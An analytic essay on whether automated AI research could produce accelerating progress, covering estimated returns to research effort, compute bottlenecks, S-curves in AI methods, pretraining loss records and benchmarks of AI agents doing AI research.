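AI research differs from these cases in ways that could shorten the waits. Gas lighting needed a network of pipes, whereas developers can copy a new training method at almost no cost. But some of the longest delays in lighting came from waiting for a discovery rather than from slow construction. About thirty years passed between the first commercial LEDs and the first white ones. These records don't include research effort, so we can't use them to estimate whether ten times as many researchers would have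 cut those thirty years to three or only to twenty-five.

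## Estimates of what research effort has bought

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for technologies with records of both research effort and progress. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people researching it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so that higher pay does not count as more effort.

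The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. By 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep the density of transistors on a chip doubling at the same pace. The yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily, while research productivity, meaning yield growth per researcher, fell by about 5% a year on average. In medicine, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

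Bloom and colleagues looked into many other cases that they could not complete. They left out Nordhaus's light prices, for example, because research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they did not know how to add that research up (quoted in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). The sample therefore favours fields where one kind of research leads to one kind of progress.

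### High returns from harder research

Falling research productivity sounds fatal to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but r can still be far above 1. When a technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whether the technology is improving quickly or slowly. The returns to research, r, also depend on how much progress those researchers made:

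| | Doublings of the technology | Doublings of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | about 21 | about 4 | about 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.3 | about 5 | about 0.3 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips, where it halved about every ten years, than in the economy as a whole, where it halved about every fourteen. But each doubling of research effort made chips about 32 times as dense and the economy only about 20% more productive.

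Davidson estimated r for computing hardware in an earlier report, using the cost of computing power and cumulative research spending. Forethought reports the results as about 7 for hardware overall and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high. These high returns did not lead to explosive growth in computing, because people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew by only about 7% a year.

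The hardware figures average over several methods. The density series covers only one paradigm, the integrated circuit, but it spans four decades of new lenses, coatings and transistor designs. Its trend is therefore less likely than that of a short series to reflect only the steep part of one method's S-curve rather than progress across successive methods.

The data for the US economy provide little evidence that adding researchers affected productivity. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so smoothly that 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect. Assuming it did have an effect, they estimate r at about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. They think a similar criticism applies to the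 other fields in Bloom and colleagues' paper.

### Five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for software, which is closer to AI research. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. To measure progress, they converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it, counting about 100 Elo points as a doubling. This gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024.

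For each of the other four fields, they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started from a deliberately vague assumption, which put r anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, and used that single rate to narrow the range. The ranges below are 90% intervals. The chess interval is calculated from the estimate's standard error of 0.15.

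| Field | Years | r | Range | Methods in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | Two: hand-written rules for judging positions, then a neural network from 2020 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Deep learning throughout, with a new network design joining the old one around 2020 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | One: deep reinforcement learning |
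| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Mostly refinements of one approach |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Refinements of methods that already existed |

(Satisfiability solvers look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Linear programming finds the best use of limited resources, for example in scheduling. The reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a program needs to learn a task.)

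These estimates come from a period when people did the research and their computers kept improving. Four of the five central values are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability solvers excludes values below 1, and the evidence for that estimate is weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' rate of progress from the two-year doubling of Moore's law and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

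Chess is the only series with a clear change of method, and it has the lowest r. One case is not enough to show that moving from one S-curve to the next lowers returns, but it fits the warning that a measurement from the early, steep part of a curve will be too high. The image-recognition series begins in 2012, when deep learning took over the field, so it leaves out decades of earlier work on neural networks that produced little visible progress. The chess figure may also be too high for this reason, because Stockfish's neural network was adapted from a technique that a programmer had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish's tests do not include that work.

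Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same estimates, gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are best, and calls that estimate weak evidence against acceleration. It also notes that the threshold of 1 strictly applies to how much work a program does on a given chip. The image-recognition figure instead measures how much computing training needs, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice is needed.

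Estimates of r can depend as much on the method of calculation as on the field. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort, as in the table for chips. For Stockfish, this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, three times the estimate from the full series. The method works when progress and effort have both settled into steady growth, and in chess they had not. Forethought used the same method to estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

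### Poor measures of effort and progress

The number of papers in a field is a poor measure of the research behind its progress, because ideas move between fields. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, relies on shortcuts between layers that came from image recognition, so a count of language papers would leave out that work. A count of all AI papers would include many that never helped anyone train a language model, and a count of staff at AI companies would leave out academic research.

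These errors bias estimates of r in different directions. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If academic research contributed much to the companies' progress, total effort grew more slowly than company figures suggest, and r is higher than those figures imply. Leaving out other inputs that grew quickly makes the estimate of r too high.

Measures of software progress can also include gains from better data. If a company reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power, the usual calculation attributes the whole gain to better software, but some of it may come from cleaner or better-chosen training data. Automated researchers could not necessarily repeat that part of the gain by thinking up algorithms. They might need expert examples, records of real work or other material from outside. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*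 cites work suggesting that most advances in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

Computing power is the most important input missing from estimates that count only researchers. AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and the amount available to them has grown enormously. If some past progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, then these estimates overstate how much the researchers contributed.

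After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If computing takes two-thirds of the research budget, and companies divide their money so that an extra dollar buys as much progress whether spent on computing or staff, then total research effort, weighted by these shares, grew about 3.2-fold a year. That puts r at 0.96, just below 1.

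That figure applies when labour and computing power grow together. If the number of chips is fixed, automation increases only labour, which has a weight of one-third, and r for the feedback loop drops to about 0.3. The same adjustment would lower the estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives labour a weight of one-half. Changing that to one-third, with everything else unchanged, lowers their central r from 1.2 to 0.8, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

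Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation in September 2026. They assumed that both software efficiency and total research effort, including computing power, triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency, which leaves out computing power for experiments, is almost the same. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues list very different estimates of how fast AI software improves. The last column below applies their method to each one:

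| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining of language models | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole training process, estimated in 2026 | 2.1 |

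Effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues did not include this increase because nobody outside the company knows what the initial share was. Including it would raise the estimated growth of effort and lower r, unless software progress had also sped up.

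They judge the feedback loop as a whole by how much a better model raises research productivity. They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived. That figure was rising when they wrote, and people still did much of the work during that period, so the gain could reach 15% as more of the research is automated.

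### Can extra researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Weighting labour at one-third assumes that the weight stays the same however much labour a company has. If an AI company had a billion researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for experiments to finish. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing power. If companies respond by using 10% more computing power per worker, σ is 1. If they increase it by more than 10%, σ is above 1, and if they hardly increase it, σ is close to 0.

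Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for automated research on fixed chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | What sustained acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | New ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

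The last condition means that progress could already have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So in practice, a σ below 1 would rule out sustained acceleration from software alone.

It would not rule out a large one-off speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is with people. The limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power start out equally important, the maximum speed-up is:

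maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

This gives about 500 for a σ of 0.9, but only 4 for a σ of two-thirds and 2 for a σ of one-half. Once the speed reached that limit, better software could no longer raise it by adding labour, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Over that period AI researchers became more expensive and computing power much cheaper, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's first model, where computing power is a simple input, this response implies a σ of 2.6, which means labour can easily replace computing power.

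Their second model counts experiments instead. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. The best models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so a test at close to full size became more expensive relative to wages. In this model, companies spent more on experiments even as their price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate of −0.1 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

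The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent one dollar on it for every three dollars spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who do no research. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90% of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu are both among Cunningham's co-authors, and that paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

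### Making experiments cheaper

Eth and Davidson reply that researchers with a fixed number of chips could still run more useful experiments as algorithms improve. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on such models. Whether this removes the bottleneck depends on what researchers need to test. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to test an idea in a model with GPT-3's abilities. They do not help if researchers need to test the idea in the largest model that the company's chips can train, because the experiments and the largest model become more powerful by the same factor. The company can still run only as many full-size tests as before.

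Researchers can avoid some full-size tests by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this is equivalent to a one-time thousandfold increase in computing power. To keep easing the computing bottleneck, automated researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating, for example by learning as much from a test at a millionth of full size as people learn from one at a thousandth.

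In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that most improve large models tend to take the most computing power to find and check. Small experiments would then be good at finding small improvements, and a company that relied on them could refine its current method quickly but miss the next one.

Eth and Davidson list other ways to save computing power. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and analyse each result more thoroughly. They could also work on prompts, scaffolds and brief additional training, which need less computing power than pretraining. Eth and Davidson also suggest that abundant researchers might move to a new paradigm, designing intelligent programs directly instead of training them. That would remove the bottleneck, but people have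 so far failed to make this change, so past returns to improving neural networks are little help in estimating how long it would take.

### Easy gains at each new scale

Growing computing power may also have kept making new, easy improvements available. Some algorithms work only in models above a certain size, and nobody had looked for them before chips were powerful enough to train such models. Researchers could make the easiest improvements at one scale, then move up to the next and do the same. Eth and Davidson point out that this would stop if computing power stopped growing. Automated researchers would have to keep searching at a scale people had already explored, and returns might diminish much faster than in the past.

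The rates of software progress above give this argument some support. Pretraining became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, compared with 1.5 times for small models, even though the same field was improving both. If progress on a fixed stock of chips looked more like progress on small models, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give an r of about 0.4 instead of 0.8, before allowing for a shortage of experiments. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at comparable rates, perhaps because new hardware let researchers try more complex ideas.

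In Olsson's terms, bigger computers may have renewed technological opportunity as researchers used it up. The lasting high returns that seem to come from a single method could then come from a series of short S-curves, each starting when more powerful chips arrived. If so, faster research would mostly mean that researchers finished each curve sooner and waited longer for the next, unless the supply of chips also grew faster.

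Eth and Davidson tried to account for all this. They started with the measured values of r for software and raised them, because those values leave out some ways of making models faster and most of the gains from entirely new abilities. They thought each omission might double r, and arrived at a range of about 1 to 4. They then halved that range to allow for fixed hardware, which gave 0.5 to 2, with lower values more likely if progress depends on large experiments.

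Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are as large as the differences between the fields they started from. Each doubling of software performance would take twice as long as the one before at the bottom of the range, and about 30% less time than the one before at the top.

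## Whether AI progress is itself a series of S-curves

Developers of language models have changed their main way of making progress several times since 2017. The usual candidates for sub-paradigms, all of them inside deep learning, are:

| Method | What it adds | Important from | Did gains flatten before the next method took over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network designs, above all the transformer | Learns more from the same computing power | 2017 | Partly: later changes to the design brought small gains |
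| Larger pretraining runs | More knowledge and better prediction | about 2020 | Yes, from 2023, but gains picked up again in 2026 |
| Instruction tuning on examples and human ratings | Does what the user asks | 2022 | No comparable record |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Solves problems in mathematics and code | 2024 | No sign of it by 2026 |
| Longer reasoning at run time | Works through a problem before answering | 2024 | Each equal gain takes several times more computing |
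| Agents | Uses tools and works for hours | 2025 | No sign of it by 2026 |

New lamps replaced old ones, but AI methods mostly build on one another. A reasoning model, for example, starts as a pretrained model. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models could already solve some of the tasks unaided. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Progress on one curve therefore made the next one possible, and several curves are now rising at once.

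### Pretraining slowed and then sped up

Pretraining has the best public record because OpenAI and Anthropic both published their records in late 2026. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, so lower is better.

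*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that they had not seen in training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts them into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token.

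| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity, which falls as pretraining improves. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But the first line averages over an uneven period. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08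 in about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the pace of 2026 is only about twice that of 2022.

The exact shape is uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the scores, and the test uses only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Anthropic's curve, measured on a different test text, also has a flat stretch. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, and was still 0.279 in February 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 that November. Loss fell about 1.6 times as fast between April and November 2026 as it did between March 2023 and June 2024, a much smaller speed-up than OpenAI's.

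Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, and that many people took GPT-4.5's disappointing release a few months later as confirmation. Raschka thinks pretraining never hit a plateau and had only become boring, while attention went to reinforcement learning and the software around agents. Whether or not progress had paused, anyone who declared pretraining's S-curve finished in 2025 would have been wrong within a year. Gas lighting recovered in a similar way after the electric bulb appeared. Pachocki thinks another "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

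### What reasoning added

Capability kept rising while the loss stayed flat. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, have nearly the same loss (log-perplexity) but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 and score 130, 133 and 140.5. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over as the source of gains while pretraining was flat, which is the succession that Kurzweil described in computing.

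Reasoning models made overall progress faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, each time fitting the curve to earlier models and using it to predict later ones. On three of the measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

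The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Several curves that keep steepening also predicted the data nearly as well as the pair of lines. Nagy and colleagues likewise could not tell from a century of computing data whether the pace had changed once or kept rising.

In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady, while Anthropic's did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching the company a year later. The second bend in the industry's leading edge could look like the start of continuous acceleration,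 but on this account it appears only because the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

If that is right, the recent acceleration came from a new sub-paradigm spreading between companies, and it need not have involved AI improving AI. But that would not explain the fall in pretraining loss during 2026, which reinforcement learning cannot affect because it comes after pretraining. That fall has also had less effect than its size suggests. Cotra and Denain estimate the speed-up in OpenAI's loss at four to ten times, but capability scores showed no comparable speed-up, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

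### What algorithmic progress consists of

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance, the usual measure of algorithmic progress, had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months, and had fallen 22,000-fold over the period. Even so, it concluded that growth in computing power had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

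Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combines many tests into one scale and puts the gain at about sixfold a year. A year later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any one training run.

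Kaplan's comparison concerns the size of the final training run. He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His account is therefore consistent with a company improving its algorithms quickly by running more experiments every year. It does not show how quickly the company would improve them with a fixed stock of chips.

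These totals don't show whether the gains came from thousands of small improvements or a few large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and measuring how much more computing the model then needed. Most individual improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Going from an older design, the LSTM, to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Improvements overlap, so their separate gains can overstate what they achieve together.

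A 7.9-fold gain is far short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of the difference by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They estimate it at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and, for an early transformer recipe, 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Developers also learned to increase training data in step with model size instead of putting most of the extra computing into bigger models, and this change too mattered more at large scale.

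| Source of the gain, at the computing scale of 2023 | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the explained gain. The pattern looks much more like a series of paradigms, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design, than a steady stream of ideas.

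It also complicates the measurement of progress. Suppose nobody discovers anything after the transformer, and companies only spend more on computing each year. Measured against an LSTM, their models would still become more "efficient" every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. Some of the past gains credited to algorithms may therefore have come from buying chips, and automated researchers on fixed hardware could not count on those gains.

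The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond that size. The LSTMs might have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and its explanation looks less adequate for 2026. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2023 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so a Claude model below 10^26 used at most about five times as much. Growth that small could not have made an old design much more valuable, so most of the improvement must have come from new methods or better data.

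Better data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from each of seven years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They think this understates the contribution of recipes, because many exist to stop very large training runs from breaking down. Larger models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text.

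Most of the gain from data came from selecting better parts of the same web pages. Patel and Han describe this as using up a finite stock, which suggests an S-curve with its own ceiling unless synthetic data can extend it. Automated researchers might climb that curve quickly, because they could run thousands of experiments testing filters on small models.

It is harder to say whether they could also find an advance as important as the transformer with limited computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two well-known models and estimates the computing power used to develop each. Among those that took substantial resources, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett still concluded that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But a count of innovations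 gives them all equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one was worth far more than the rest combined.

### A forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025 fit an approaching plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. A single S-curve fitted to these data put the inflection point, where growth is fastest and begins to slow, in June 2025.

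Their more detailed model gives separate S-curves to base ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary tuning, and to reasoning:

time horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

Here a and b are constants, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fit placed the bend for base ability in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast nearly matched METR's exponential up to July 2026, then levelled off while METR's kept climbing.

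Multiplying S-curves can look like steady exponential growth for a long time. If better pretraining, better reasoning and better tools each double the time horizon every year, together they raise it eightfold a year. As each one flattens, growth drops to fourfold a year, then twofold, then stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for evenly spaced curves. With a fixed set of methods, the growth rate can only fall. It rises when a new method is added, as reasoning was in 2024, so Ge and colleagues say further breakthroughs would be needed to keep growth exponential.

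The ceiling is the weak point, because early measurements contain very little information about it. When a standard S-curve starts far below its ceiling, its early growth is almost exactly exponential. The invented curves below all start at 1 and double every year at first.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
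| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four years, two S-curves, one with a ceiling ten times the other's, differ by about 13%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI. The lower curve reaches its bend only after six and a half years. An analyst who fits an S-curve before then can estimate a ceiling, but a small error in the latest data point can make the estimate several times larger. Magee's S-curve for components per chip went wrong in this way and levelled off about 100,000 times too low.

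Ge and colleagues believed that their single curve had already passed its bend, which ought to make its ceiling easier to estimate. But they based that judgement on a handful of models from 2025. They also minimised errors in the time horizon itself, rather than in its logarithm as METR did, so the longest horizons dominated their fit. They acknowledge that the comparison with METR's curve is unfair and that their detailed model has more parameters to adjust. Whether a curve bends can also depend on the scale used. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

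Later results have gone against both forecasts. A standard S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The single curve reaches that point in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of about two hours, so it should level off at around four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in between, but the estimate is about three times the predicted ceiling.

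Testing the detailed model requires data from after July 2026, and the AECI offers an indirect test. Released Claude models gained 29 points in the 16 months to June 2026, or about 1.8 a month. They gained another 9.5 by September, or about 3.2 a month, and an unreleased model scored nearly seven points higher in November. The index does not measure time horizons, and five months is a short period, but the scores show no plateau.

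The model was also wrong about which part would flatten. It predicted that base ability would begin to flatten in late 2024, but pretraining improved faster in 2026 than at any other time in OpenAI's published record. Ge and colleagues had said that a breakthrough could prevent the plateau, so this result doesn't refute their picture of progress as multiplied S-curves. The forecast failed because the model could not predict when a new curve would begin or an old one would start rising again.

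### Whether the next method will be ready

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if language models need a new paradigm, human-level AI isn't necessarily far off. People who expect AI progress to stall often say that it is, for this reason. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important idea should take about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within five years.

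Alexander expects the true wait to be shorter, because the number of researchers is growing quickly and AI will add to it. A new method would also catch up faster than the transformer did. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to build up the computing power, which now exists. He also thinks laboratories already have proposals for successors "lying around" but do not pursue them because language models still improve with scale. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives, and then progress to resume where it left off.

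The same rule of thumb gives a 25% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years, but the rule isn't very informative when it's based on a single past wait. Alexander's argument about idle proposals has better support, at least for smaller steps. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a year and a half into the flat stretch in its pretraining and before the disappointment over GPT-4.5. When pretraining became attractive again, it improved too.

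Both of those successes stayed within the language-model family. Alexander names two prominent sceptics who think human-level AI needs something from outside that family. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects human-level AI to use deep learning but not language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be only part of it. Their claims have become harder to defend as language models have improved. Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Such results show that language models have not yet reached a ceiling, but they don't rule one out.

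If the sceptics are right about the ceiling on language models, faster work would bring developers to it sooner without necessarily showing them what to do next. Automated researchers trained on the existing literature might be better at combining known ideas than at finding a different kind of model, though nobody has measured this well. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important new design may look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, until someone trains it at large scale, as the first LEDs looked worse than fluorescent tubes. Automated researchers could propose a thousand successors in a week, but a company with a fixed number of chips could train only a few of them at that scale.

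## Experiments with AI systems that do AI research

Since 2024, several groups have given AI agents research problems and compared the agents' results with people's. Records of these experiments show how quickly an agent's gains shrink as it uses more time or computing power, and often what kind of idea produced each gain.

An early example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024. Agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had longer. METR (2026) explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A fast agent that can reach only the low branches beats a slower person with a ladder at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. Running the agent again does not double the harvest, because it has already picked those apples.

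A company staffed by such agents would progress quickly with each method and then stall. Whether automated research would follow the same pattern depends partly on how far newer agents can go beyond existing methods.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models released since 2023 on eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training text and making models resist malicious prompts. It was meant to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it programs, so the model under test never runs code. Instead, it describes each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which carries it out on a single graphics processor and reports back. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall.

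Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient with experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

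Efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, measured by how far a model's final score exceeds that of a deliberately weak solution, shows no such acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

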